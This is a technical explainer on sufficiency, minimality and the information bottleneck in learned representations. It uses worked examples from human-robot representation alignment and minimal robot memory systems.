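# Minimal sufficient representations and the information bottleneck in robots and other learned models

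## What makes a representation sufficient and minimal

A learned model, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. It usually turns its raw observations into an internal summary, called a representation, and computes its prediction or action from that summary. Anything the summary leaves out cannot affect that prediction or action.

People who study human-robot interaction want a representation to keep everything that matters to the person the robot works for (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). Both terms come from statistics, where sufficiency has had an exact meaning since 1922 and minimality since 1950, and both can be expressed in bits using information theory. The information bottleneck is a training objective that trades one off against the other.

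*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) introduces the idea with a robot that carries a coffee mug. To do this well, the robot might attend to the efficiency of its path, the tilt of the mug, and the distance from its user's possessions. The person's representation, φ_H, consists of the aspects of the task that the person attends to when doing or judging it, and φ_R is the robot's representation. Each is a function that maps a history of observations to a summary. The simplest φ_R is the identity, which passes the sensor readings on unchanged, but a designer can also list features by hand or a network can learn them. The paper calls φ_R sufficient if φ_H can be recovered from it, and minimal if it also leaves out aspects irrelevant to the task, since the robot could learn spurious correlations from them.

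### Information in bits

In a toy version of the mug task, the robot observes whether the mug is full, whether a laptop is near, and which of four colours the tablecloth has. The three facts are independent and every value is equally likely, so the observation X has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 equally likely states. The target Y is whether the person watching says "slow down". Whatever the tablecloth's colour, the probability of "slow down" is 0.9 if the mug is full and the laptop is near, 0.5 if only one of those holds, and 0.1 if neither does.

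Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For 16 equally likely states this is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or four yes/no questions: one for the mug, one for the laptop, and two for the colour. The person says "slow down" half the time overall, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Half of the 16 states are clear cases (both conditions hold, or neither does), where the answer is split 90/10 and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. The other half are mixed cases, where the answer is split 50/50 and 1 bit remains. So H(Y|X) = ½ × 0.469 + ½ × 1, or about 0.734 bits.

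Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.734 ≈ 0.266 bits

Mutual information is symmetric in its two arguments, never negative, and zero exactly when the variables are independent. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much information X adds about Y when Z is already known. The robot's four bits of observation contain roughly a quarter of a bit of information about what the person will say. In half the states the person's answer is a coin toss that no sensor can predict, which limits how much information any observation can contain about it.

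The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only if p and q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Mutual information is the average, over observations x, of the divergence of the distribution of answers given x from the overall distribution of answers. In the toy task, the divergence is 0.531 bits for "full, laptop near" and for "empty, laptop far", and zero for the mixed states, where the answer is 50/50, as it is overall. The average is again 0.266 bits, all of it from the two clear cases. Similarly, for a representation Z, I(X;Z) is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over observations, and methods for training networks under a bottleneck start from this form.

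One inequality does most of the work in what follows. A representation Z depends on the target only by way of the observation, a dependence usually drawn as a chain, Y → X → Z. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Applying a function to data cannot create new information, as Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. Processing can only preserve or lose information about the target. In the mug example, no representation can therefore hold more than 0.266 bits about the person's answer, whatever network computes it.

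### Sufficient statistics, and minimal ones

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistics as "the reduction of data", by which he meant replacing more numbers than anyone can take in with a few that contain as much of the relevant information as possible, ideally all of it. In his terms, a statistic is any quantity calculated from a sample, and it is sufficient for an unknown parameter if no other statistic calculated from the same sample provides any additional information about that parameter.

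His example is estimating the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) population from either the average size of the deviations from the mean or the average of their squares. Both estimates approach the right value as the sample grows, but the first needs 14 per cent more observations to be as precise as the second. The average of the squares keeps all the sample's information about the spread, while the average size of the deviations loses some of it.

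Fisher's criterion does not guarantee reduction, though, because an unchanged copy of the complete data set is also sufficient. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) notes that the same is true of learned representations, where a statistic that copies its input is sufficient without extracting anything.

Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It therefore distinguishes between two samples only if every other sufficient statistic does too. They also gave a method for finding it. Any statistic sorts possible samples into groups, where samples in one group get the same value. A minimal sufficient statistic puts two samples in the same group exactly when the ratio of their probabilities stays constant as the unknown parameter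 varies, because then seeing one rather than the other favours no value of the parameter.

For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, two sequences satisfy this condition when they contain the same number of heads. Grouping them this way sorts the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses into 11 groups, which preserves the number of heads and discards the order of the tosses.

A minimal sufficient statistic isn't always much smaller than the data. For a sample from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric like the normal but has much heavier tails, Lehmann and Scheffé found that the minimal sufficient statistic for the centre is the whole sample in sorted order. It discards only the order in which the observations arrived. A sufficient statistic is minimal when nothing more can be discarded without losing information about the parameter, even if that means keeping almost everything.

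Most distributions lack a small minimal sufficient statistic, which is reason enough to look for a relaxed version of the requirement. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun make a stronger claim that often motivates the information bottleneck, that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the 1950 theorem, which shows that one exists whenever the data are lists of real numbers and the distributions have densities in a fairly general sense.

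### The same definitions for a learned representation

Fisher's unknown was a fixed parameter. A robot's unknown is a variable that changes from one situation to the next, such as what the person will say, and its representation may involve randomness, since an encoder (the network that maps observations to a representation) can add noise. The definitions carry over with small changes. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) defines sufficiency directly for a pair of variables: a summary of X is sufficient for inferring Y if, once the summary is known, X and Y are independent. Achille and Soatto state the pair of conditions for a learned Z, noise included:

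- Z is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that it reaches the ceiling.
- Z is minimal if, in addition, I(X;Z) is as small as it can be for any sufficient representation.

That independence and the equality in bits are the same condition takes only a few lines to prove, and *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives the proof. Count the information that X and Z jointly hold about Y in two ways. Starting from X, the total is I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds, and Z adds nothing because it came from X. Starting from Z, the total is I(Z;Y) plus whatever X still adds, I(X;Y|Z). Hence

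I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)

The left side is zero when the observation adds no information about Y once Z is known, and the right side is zero when Z contains as much information about Y as the observation does.

### The mug, worked through

Here are five things the robot could keep from its observation, with how many bits of information each holds about the observation and about the person's answer.

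| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything observed | 4 bits | 0.266 | sufficient |
| Fullness and nearness | 2 bits | 0.266 | sufficient |
| How many of the two conditions hold (0, 1 or 2) | 1.5 bits | 0.266 | sufficient and minimal |
| Fullness only | 1 bit | 0.119 | insufficient |
| Tablecloth colour only | 2 bits | 0 | insufficient |

The three-valued code takes 1.5 bits rather than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 because its values aren't equally likely. Exactly one condition holds half the time, both hold a quarter of the time, and neither holds a quarter of the time.

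Lehmann and Scheffé's recipe produces this code directly when the person's answer replaces the unknown parameter. For each of the 16 states, we divide its probability given "slow down" by its probability given silence. The ratio is 9 for the four states with a full mug and a near laptop, 1 for the eight with only one of the two, and 1/9 for the four with neither. Merging states with equal ratios reduces the 16 states to three.

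No sufficient representation, even a noisy one, can hold fewer than 1.5 bits about the observation. If Z is sufficient, the chance of "slow down" given Z must equal the chance given the full observation, whichever observation produced that Z. Z therefore determines whether the chance is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, so the three-valued code can be computed from Z. By the data processing inequality, Z must then hold at least as many bits about the observation as the code does.

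The minimal code holds 1.5 bits about the observation but only 0.266 bits about the answer. This is because the code records how likely the person is to object, and specifying that likelihood takes more bits than it provides about any single yes-or-no answer.

Achille and Soatto call a variable like the tablecloth a nuisance because it affects the observation but is independent of the target. They prove that the information a sufficient Z holds about any nuisance is at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y), so reducing I(X;Z) lowers this limit for every nuisance at once, including ones nobody listed. With the full observation, the limit is 3.73 bits, and the tablecloth accounts for 2 of them. The minimal code lowers the limit to 1.23 bits and holds no information about the tablecloth. The limit doesn't reach zero because the person's answers are noisy. Achille and Soatto also equate minimality with the greatest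 possible insensitivity to nuisances, but this requires the label to be close to a fixed function of the input. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but less so for a person who says "slow down" half the time in identical circumstances.

The robot's performance would not reveal which of the three sufficient codes it had, because all three permit equally good predictions. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficient representation stays sufficient when any further variable computed from the observation is added to it, so the lowest achievable prediction error separates sufficient representations from insufficient ones but cannot identify the minimal one. A designer who wants a minimal representation has to require minimality separately.

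Exact sufficiency is also sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Suppose the person says "slow down" with probability 0.51, rather than 0.5, when the mug is empty and the laptop is near. The two kinds of mixed state then have different ratios, so the recipe keeps them apart, and the minimal code grows from 1.5 bits to 2. The extra half bit adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the answer. Few people would think it worth keeping, and the information bottleneck makes it possible to drop it by penalizing each bit in the code.

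### Sufficient for what?

The three-valued code gives "full mug, laptop far" and "empty mug, laptop near" the same value. This is correct for predicting "slow down", since the person reacts identically to both scenes. But the same person would describe the scenes differently. In the first, there is coffee to spill but little to spill it on. In the second, a hard mug is close to an expensive laptop. The code's middle value means "exactly one of the two conditions holds", which is true of both scenes, but hardly anyone would explain a robot slowing down that way.

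Minimality also doesn't determine how the information is encoded. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* shows that when each observation has a single best action, any two minimal representations hold the same information but may use entirely different coordinates. The robot could store its three values as 0, 1 and 2, or as three arbitrary points in a fifty-dimensional space. The bit counts would be the same, although a person reading the stored values would notice the difference.

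Whether a representation is sufficient and minimal depends on the chosen target. If the robot has to predict whether the person wants the mug kept upright, and that depends only on whether the mug is full, then fullness alone is minimal at one bit. The three-valued code that was ideal for the previous target is now insufficient, because it determines whether the mug is full only when both conditions hold or neither does. It gives no information about fullness in the mixed states, so it retains half of the one bit needed. If the person worries about coffee stains on a white cloth, the tablecloth is no longer a nuisance.

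Fisher had already noted that statisticians used different methods on the same tables of smallpox recovery among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients because they disagreed about whether the proportion vaccinated was relevant to the inquiry. He traced the confusion to a change in what counted as relevant.

The way of scoring mistakes matters as well. Suppose the robot only has to guess whether the person will speak, and every wrong guess costs the same. With all four bits it errs 30 per cent of the time (10 per cent in the clear cases, 50 in the mixed ones). With fullness alone, guessing "slow down" whenever the mug is full, it also errs 30 per cent of the time. For that purpose one bit is enough, even though it holds less than half of the available information about the answer. Nearness alone would do just as well, and neither of these codes is a relabelling of the other. (That is no counterexample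 to the uniqueness result, because in the mixed states the two guesses tie and there is no single best action.)

For a robot that works with people, the target could capture either what the person says or what the person attends to. If φ_H is the pair of facts the person has in mind, fullness and nearness, then the two-bit representation is minimal, and the three-valued code fails Bobu and colleagues' test because no mapping can recover the pair from the count. A robot that learns only from "slow down" and silence gets no evidence to distinguish the two mixed cases.

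## Why a robot's representation should be minimal

A robot that learns from a person has to work out what that person was paying attention to, and Bobu and colleagues attribute many failures of robot learning to getting this wrong. In their formalism, the two share a world but perceive it through different sensors. The person has eyes and ears, while the robot receives joint angles, camera images and perhaps the positions of a few objects. Neither observes the full state of the world, so each acts on a summary of its own observation history, φ_H(o_H) for the person and φ_R(o_R) for the robot.

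The mismatch matters because everything the person teaches depends on φ_H. In imitation learning, the robot copies demonstrated actions that the person chose using φ_H(o_H). The robot must reproduce them using φ_R(o_R), which works only if φ_R captures everything φ_H captures. In reward learning, the robot uses demonstrations, corrections or comparisons to estimate a reward function (a score for how desirable each state is to the person) and then plans to maximize it. The person's feedback again reflects φ_H, but the robot interprets it using φ_R.

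A representation can fail by leaving something out. The paper gives the example of a floor-sweeping robot that represents only how much dust it has collected. Its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, because the representation doesn't distinguish fresh dust from dust the robot has just dropped.

It can also fail by including too much. Suppose that in every demonstration of the mug task with a laptop nearby, the tablecloth happened to be white. A network that receives the colour could learn to slow down for white tablecloths, match every demonstration, and then carry a full mug briskly past a laptop on a blue one. Demonstrations covering all the combinations would prevent this, but there are 16 combinations with the colour included and only four without it, and each demonstration costs somebody's time. So the argument for minimality is partly about the price of human data: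 every irrelevant aspect is one more thing that the person's examples have to vary. (Whether a penalty on size actually gets rid of spurious features is a separate question.)

### Four desiderata and one measure

Bobu and colleagues ask four things of a robot's representation:

1. It captures every relevant aspect of the task, so that some reward function defined on it matches the person's true objective.
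2. It captures no irrelevant aspects.
3. Learning it takes as little of the person's time and effort as possible.
4. People can interpret it, and the robot can use it to explain itself.

They then define a measure of alignment, ψ, and look for the robot representation that maximizes it:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

The sum runs over sequences of states s, where o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of the same sequence. The matrix F translates the robot's representation into a guess at the person's, and the squared distance between the guess and φ_H(o_H) is the recovery error. Taking the minimum over F means using the best translation. If the error is zero, the robot's representation contains everything in the person's, which is the first desideratum. The second appears as dim(Φ_R), the number of dimensions (separate numbers) in the robot's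 representation. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much extra recovery error to accept in order to remove one dimension.

The third desideratum, that φ_H be easy to recover, is the reason F is a matrix. The robot could in principle ask the person to label situations with φ_H and train a neural network to translate, but such a flexible translator might need a great many labels before it worked reliably in every state, and the person would not find that easy. The paper therefore calls for a translator of low complexity. Learning theory offers several formal measures of complexity, but the paper uses linear maps because empirical work suggests that they are a good proxy.

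Linearity also makes the dimension penalty effective, as the mug task shows. We can encode each yes/no fact as +1 or −1 and the tablecloth's colour as two such numbers. φ_H is then the pair of facts the person has in mind (fullness and nearness), and each of the 16 states counts once.

| Robot's representation | Dimensions | Best linear recovery error | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything observed | 4 | 0 | −4λ |
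| Fullness and nearness | 2 | 0 | −2λ |
| How many of the two conditions hold (centred on zero) | 1 | 16 | −16 − λ |
| Fullness only | 1 | 16 | −16 − λ |
| All 16 states numbered in order, as a single number | 1 | 16.9 | −16.9 − λ |

The pair scores 2λ higher than the full observation, so dropping the tablecloth improves the score for any positive λ. The last row stores a single number that identifies the state exactly. If the translator could be any function, it would recover both facts perfectly from that number, and the row would score −λ, the best in the table, even though it still includes the tablecloth. A designer could then pack any finite representation into one number, which would make the penalty on dimensions meaningless. With a linear translator, no single number gets the error below 16, so two independent facts need two dimensions.

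However, the weight λ has no natural scale. Dropping nearness from the pair removes one λ but adds 16 to the error, so it lowers the total only if λ is greater than 16. If the sum ran over 1,600 state sequences instead of 16, the same omission would add 1,600. The sum also counts rare and common states equally, unlike the averages that define mutual information.

The formula has no term for the fourth desideratum. The authors argue that easy recovery provides it with little extra work, because the robot can show the person situations labelled with its translated representation, and the person can check the labels. The translator itself still has to be made understandable, for example with tools that turn it into language or pictures.

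This seems a little optimistic. The labels show only the part of φ_R that F maps onto φ_H. A robot that kept all four numbers would label fullness and nearness correctly in every scene, even if its policy reacted to the tablecloth, and the person couldn't tell from the labels. If the representation contained only fullness and nearness, the policy could react to nothing else. So minimality matters for explanation as well as for learning.

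### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and sorted the representations in them into four types. They compared the types by size and by how easily φ_H can be recovered from each.

The identity representation leaves the learning algorithm to extract what matters from the raw observations. It contains everything the sensors can provide about φ_H, but it is as large as the observation history, which for a camera means many pixels at every time step. This makes φ_H hard to extract, and good performance over a wide range of conditions can take thousands of demonstrations per task. Meta-learning reduces this number by reusing data from many earlier tasks, but someone must then know in advance what kinds of task the robot will face.

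A feature set is a list of d functions, each of which measures one named aspect of the task, such as the distance from the robot's gripper to the table. Its size grows linearly with the number of features. People can read the list, and if it is complete, φ_H is easy to recover from it. But nobody can list in advance everything that users might care about. If an aspect is missing, no translator can restore it, and if the list has too many features, spurious correlations become a problem again. Researchers have responded with ways to detect a missing feature and teach it to the robot afterwards. One is the feature trace, a structured form of input that gives the robot many comparisons of a feature's value with little human effort.

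Feature embeddings are vectors that a neural network learns all at once. The designer keeps them small by fixing the number of dimensions, but no single dimension has to correspond to anything in particular. Unsupervised embeddings come from proxy tasks that need no human labels, such as reconstructing the observation or predicting the next one, so they may separate the world into factors that are useful for the proxy task but irrelevant to the person. The survey cites evidence that when such factors do match human concepts, the match is mostly due to spurious correlations. Supervised embeddings use human input about the representation itself, which makes them more likely to capture what matters but requires more work from the person. The system's designer may be able to interpret either kind, but that doesn't mean its user can.

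Graphs represent a task as nodes and links. A knowledge graph might contain "mug" and "table", linked by the relation "on top of". People find graphs easy to interpret, and recovery is easy if the graph is complete. But the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes (45 pairs for 10 objects, 4,950 for 100), and building a comprehensive graph takes considerable human effort. Learned embeddings of graphs reduce that effort but are less interpretable.

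The paper concludes that, across all four types, better structure brings better alignment and always requires more human effort. A designer can put that effort into collecting task data, building the structure by hand, or devising good proxy tasks.

### Studies that measured alignment

Very few researchers have measured how well a robot's representation matches a person's. In their survey, Bobu and colleagues found three studies that did, all using a squared-error distance between representations or between rewards computed from them. None included graphs, and each shares at least one author with the survey.

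Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) compared the identity representation with a supervised embedding they trained on both human task data and proxy tasks. The embedding was up to 60 per cent better aligned.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argues for teaching features one at a time before learning how to combine them into a reward. Many different sets of features can explain the same few demonstrations, so a network that learns both at once often gets the features wrong. The survey reports that a feature set learned directly from a person had about a third of the alignment error of the identity representation. When the learned features were noisy, the two errors were comparable.

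For their appendix, Bobu and colleagues recalculated these results using ψ. The true φ_H consisted of one, two or three features of a manipulation task. Features that an expert taught on a real robot were better aligned than the raw observations. The gap narrowed when the features came from a simulator, or from novice users working with one, and many of these features were noisy.

They did the same for *SIRL* (2023), short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, where the true φ_H had four features and the robot arm had seven degrees of freedom. The embedding learned from human supervision was better aligned than the raw observations or an unsupervised embedding from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With too little human data, the supervised embedding also scored poorly. The unsupervised embedding did no better than the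 raw observations, and sometimes slightly worse. The unsupervised embedding did better in a simpler grid world, apparently because the factors of variation were easier to separate there.

These results support learning the right structure from people, but they are much weaker evidence for minimality. The feature sets and supervised embeddings were small, but they also contained information from a person about what mattered, and no comparison separates the two advantages. The unsupervised embedding on the robot arm comes closest to a test of smallness alone. It was compact but learned without human guidance, and it gave no improvement. The recalculated scores also gave each dimension a weight of only λ = 0.0001, so 1,000 superfluous dimensions would add a penalty of just 0.1. Unless the recovery errors were also tiny, the scores mostly reflect recovery.

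Another limitation is that the researchers knew φ_H because they had chosen it. With an actual user, nobody has a list of features to compare against. Users also attend to different things, so for a robot that serves several people, the researchers suggest using the union of the users' representations, aligning with each person separately, or starting from the union and specializing. Under the first option, a minimal representation for a household has to include everything that any member cares about.

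### Robot brains with as few states as possible

Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, ask how little a robot could remember and still do its task. Their route to minimality does not involve a person. In an earlier version of the theory, *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) call a system minimal sufficient if removing anything from it makes the tasks unsolvable. "Information" here means what an agent can distinguish, as in von Neumann's theory of games in which players cannot see everything, and the basic theory of these systems needs no probabilities.

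The robot's "brain" and the outside world (including the robot's body) are two transition systems, meaning sets of states with rules for moving between them. Each one's output is the other's input. With s for the state of the world, o for a sensor reading, m for the state of the robot's memory and a for an action, one step looks like this (the letters differ from the paper's, which clash with those used above):

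o = h(s)  m′ = g(m, o)  a = π(m′)  s′ = f(s, a)

The sensor h turns the state of the world into a reading, g updates the memory, the policy π picks an action from the new memory state, and f gives the next state of the world. The starting states determine everything that follows. Noise enters as extra inputs to h and f.

A robot's most complete memory is its entire history of actions and readings. Storing this soon becomes impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A smaller memory groups histories together and treats each group as a single state. Sakcak and colleagues call a grouping sufficient if the robot can keep track of its current group without going back to the history. This requires that when two histories in the same group are followed by the same action and reading, the longer histories also share a group. They call the resulting set of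 memory states and update rules an information transition system.

By this definition, a memory with only one state is sufficient, because it never needs updating. The task must therefore be specified separately, as a set of distinctions that the memory must preserve. The minimal sufficient refinement is the coarsest grouping that preserves those distinctions and can still be updated. For deterministic transition systems, *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) states that this refinement exists and is unique, and the 2023 paper adds that it is unique up to renaming the states. The refinement plays the same role for histories as the minimal sufficient statistic does for samples.

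Uniqueness applies only to the robot's internal system. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* observes that a robot can in a sense "know" that this system is minimal but cannot know the same about its environment, because the world may contain differences that no sequence of actions and sensor readings would reveal.

### The red and green gates

Their worked example is a robot in a ring-shaped space divided into regions by coloured gates. Every region has exactly one red gate and one green gate. The robot's sensor registers the colour of each gate it passes through, and an observer who sees only these readings wants to know whether the robot has kept going in one direction around the ring.

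If the robot has kept moving in the same direction, the colours must alternate, because a robot that enters a region through the red gate leaves through the green one. Two readings of the same colour in a row mean that it turned back. The task therefore divides histories into two groups, "consistent so far" and "not consistent", but an observer who records only the group can't always update it after the next reading. For example, red-green and red-green-red are both consistent, but if the next reading is green, the first becomes inconsistent and the second stays consistent.

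The minimal sufficient refinement has four states:

- no reading yet
- consistent, and the last gate was red
- consistent, and the last gate was green
- turned back at some point

No two of these four states can be merged. Merging "turned back" with any of the others would lose the distinction the task is about. Merging "no reading yet" with "last gate was red" would make updating impossible, because a red reading shows a reversal in the second state but not in the first. The same reasoning rules out the other pairs. Four states are enough for all of the more than one million possible histories of 20 readings. The observer doesn't need to know how many regions there are, which one the robot is in, or which way round it is going.

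Now suppose the robot has to act, going round the ring without turning back. It has two ways of bouncing around a region, one that lets it through green gates but not red ones, and one that does the reverse. After a red gate it uses the green-passing motion, and after a green gate the red-passing one. This works as long as its bouncing eventually takes it to every stretch of the region's boundary. The minimal memory for this policy has only three states, fewer than watching the robot requires, because the robot never turns back and so needs no state for having done so.

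Minimality for planning must be defined relative to a policy. A sensor that detects whether the robot has reached its goal makes the only distinction the task requires, but it doesn't show the robot how to get there. Sakcak and colleagues therefore start from a policy that works and look for the smallest memory that produces the same actions. A different policy for the same task may need a different memory, and the theory does not identify the best policy.

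Some tasks allow much less compression. In another of their examples, a robot travels along an L-shaped corridor whose two lengths it doesn't know. It moves right until it is blocked, then up until it is blocked again. If the task is to determine the robot's exact position and the shape of the corridor, the minimal memory has to keep every possibility that the readings haven't ruled out. If the task is just to carry out the motion, the robot only needs to remember whether the first blockage has happened.

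Familiar estimation methods such as the Kalman filter also fit this framework. The filter, a standard way of tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, reduces an entire history to a mean and a covariance matrix. When the system is linear and its noise is Gaussian, the filter needs only those to process the next measurement, so the summary is sufficient. Engineers often build robots that rely on such estimates of their own position, but the robot in the ring does its task without estimating its position.

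Later papers have developed this account. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) focuses on internal systems that accomplish a task once they are coupled to the world, and makes the robot's initial state part of the definition. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) applies the same tools, transition systems and groupings, to scene graphs, which describe the objects in a scene and the relations between them in a form people can read.

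### What each account counts as minimal

The same representation can be nearly ideal under one account and insufficient under the other. Suppose a person watching the robot in the ring cares only whether it has turned back. If φ_R is just that yes/no value, it has one dimension and no recovery error, so ψ is nearly as high as possible. Under Sakcak and colleagues' account, this representation is insufficient because the robot cannot update it. The accounts differ because Bobu and colleagues define φ_R as a function of the whole history of observations, and their measure does not penalize storing that history.

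If the person instead thinks about which of, say, six regions the robot is in, the verdicts are reversed. The three-state memory is sufficient and minimal for the policy, but no translator can recover the region from it, so it is insufficient by Bobu and colleagues' standard even though the robot never makes a mistake.

They also measure size in different units, dimensions and states. The observer's four states could be encoded in one dimension, as a number from 0 to 3, or in four, as four numbers of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. A Kalman filter has a fixed number of dimensions but infinitely many possible states. The information bottleneck uses a third unit, bits. ψ also allows a little recovery error in exchange for a smaller representation, whereas in the other account two memory states either can be merged or can't.

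It's not obvious which notion of sufficiency a designer should prefer. A standard based on solving the task is easier to check than one based on matching a person's representation, and it lets the robot use things the person doesn't know about. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that can see a useful tool hidden from the person, and they would rather have the robot teach the person about the tool than leave it out, as a representation that is minimal with respect to φ_H would.

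The theory of minimal robot brains doesn't require memory states to mean anything to a person. Sakcak and colleagues draw on a view of cognition in which the structures a brain needs emerge from its interaction with the world, without needing meaningful components decided in advance. "The last gate was red" is easy to understand because the example is simple. A minimal memory for a harder task could group histories in ways that no one has words for.

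Neither account provides a general method for finding the representation it defines. Sakcak and colleagues describe the search for a minimal system that supports a policy as an open algorithmic problem, and they leave the trade-off between a policy's performance and its memory to future work. Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical solution to their objective, but they argue that writing it down helps show where human-robot interaction can borrow from the rest of machine learning. For example, they point to information bottleneck methods for the requirement that a representation be minimal.

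## The information bottleneck objective and how far it matches the requirement

Information theory measures how many bits a signal contains, but Shannon deliberately left aside whether those bits matter to the person receiving them. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) wanted to measure relevance as well. Rate distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, finds the fewest bits that keep the average distortion below a given level. It requires a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to replace each signal with each codeword. This function determines which features of the signal survive, and often nobody knows the right one. For example, a transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps every word, but nobody can write down exactly which differences in sound a listener can do without.

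The paper's alternative is to name a second variable, Y, and count as relevant whatever the signal reveals about it. For a recording, Y could be the words or the identity of the speaker, and each choice makes different features relevant. An encoder p(z|x) gives the probability of each codeword z for each observation x, and the information bottleneck chooses the encoder that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

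I(X;Z) is the complexity of the code. The weight β limits how many bits a code may use on the observation for each bit it gains about the target. At β = 5, the limit is five bits. At β = 0, information about the target doesn't count, and the best code gives every observation the same codeword. Some papers put β on I(X;Z) instead, so that a large β means strong compression. All values of β below follow the formula above, converted where necessary.

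### The trade-off in the mug task

In the mug task, X has 16 equally likely states and Y is whether the person says "slow down". A two-valued code could separate "full mug, laptop near" from everything else. It takes the first value a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.811 bits about X. In the other twelve states the person says "slow down" 37 per cent of the time on average, and the code carries 0.172 bits about Y. Encoding fullness alone is worse on both counts, because it carries more about X (1 bit) and less about Y (0.119 bits).

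The last three columns give the value of the objective at three settings of β. Lower is better.

| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 4 | β = 6 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (the same value for every state) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full and near, against the rest | 0.811 | 0.172 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.91 |
| How many of the two conditions hold | 1.5 | 0.266 | 0.44 | −0.09 | −1.16 |
| Fullness only | 1 | 0.119 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
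| Everything observed | 4 | 0.266 | 2.94 | 2.41 | 1.34 |

The two-valued code is better than sending nothing once 0.172β exceeds 0.811, at a β of about 4.7. The three-valued count uses another 0.689 bits and keeps another 0.094 bits about the answer, so it is best above a β of about 7.3. Fullness alone is never best, and neither is the full observation, which uses 2.5 bits more than the count and adds no information about the answer.

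All these codes are deterministic, meaning that each state always gets the same value. Noisy encoders can do better. For example, an encoder could output A when both conditions hold, B when neither does, and choose between A and B by coin toss in the mixed states. Its output carries only 0.5 bits about the state, because it is random in half the states. It keeps 0.119 bits about the answer, as much as encoding fullness alone, with half as many bits about the state. It scores better on the objective than sending nothing once β exceeds about 4.2.

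### Finding the best encoder

Tishby and colleagues proved that any optimal encoder satisfies three equations at once. With divergences in bits, and N(x) as the number that makes the probabilities for each x add up to one, they are

p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β · KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σ_x p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

The first equation usually assigns an observation to a codeword that gives a similar distribution over Y, with some preference for codewords already in frequent use. A larger β makes the assignment sharper. The KL divergence is the distortion function, and it follows from the objective and the choice of Y instead of being chosen separately.

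The equations are circular, because the encoder depends on the codewords' frequencies and predictions, which in turn depend on the encoder. The paper's algorithm therefore starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the encoder from the current frequencies p(z) and predictions p(y|z).
2. Compute new frequencies from that encoder.
3. Compute new predictions from that encoder.

For the mug task at β = 4, we can start from the coin-tossing code. A and B each occur half the time, and the chance of "slow down" is 0.7 given A and 0.3 given B. When both conditions hold, the true chance is 0.9, which is 0.168 bits from A's prediction and 1.146 bits from B's. By the first equation, A is then about 15 times as likely as B, so its probability in that state drops from 1 to 0.94. States where only one condition holds are equally far from both codewords and stay at 50/50, while states where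 neither holds mirror those where both do. The new predictions are 0.675 and 0.325. A's probability falls to 0.91 on the next round and settles at 0.88. The resulting code uses 0.241 bits, keeps 0.0693 bits about "slow down", and scores −0.036, so it beats silence at β = 4, which no code in the table does.

No step can increase the quantity that the algorithm minimizes, and that quantity can't fall below zero, so the process converges. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* points out that the original paper doesn't address how quickly. Different starting points can lead to different solutions. An encoder whose output doesn't depend on its input also satisfies all three equations, so an algorithm that starts with one stays there.

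For small β silence is in fact the best solution, as Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, explain. A code can't hold more information about the target than about the observation, so at β ≤ 1 no code can beat silence. The threshold is usually higher. They show that some code beats silence whenever there is a numerical function h of the observation for which

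β > Var(h(X)) / Var(E[h(X)|Y])

where E[h(X)|Y] is the average of h given the target's value. In the mug task, let h be the number of conditions that hold. Its variance is 0.5. Its average is 1.4 when the person says "slow down" and 0.6 when they don't, and the variance of those averages is 0.16. The ratio is 3.125, and for this task no code of any kind beats silence below that value.

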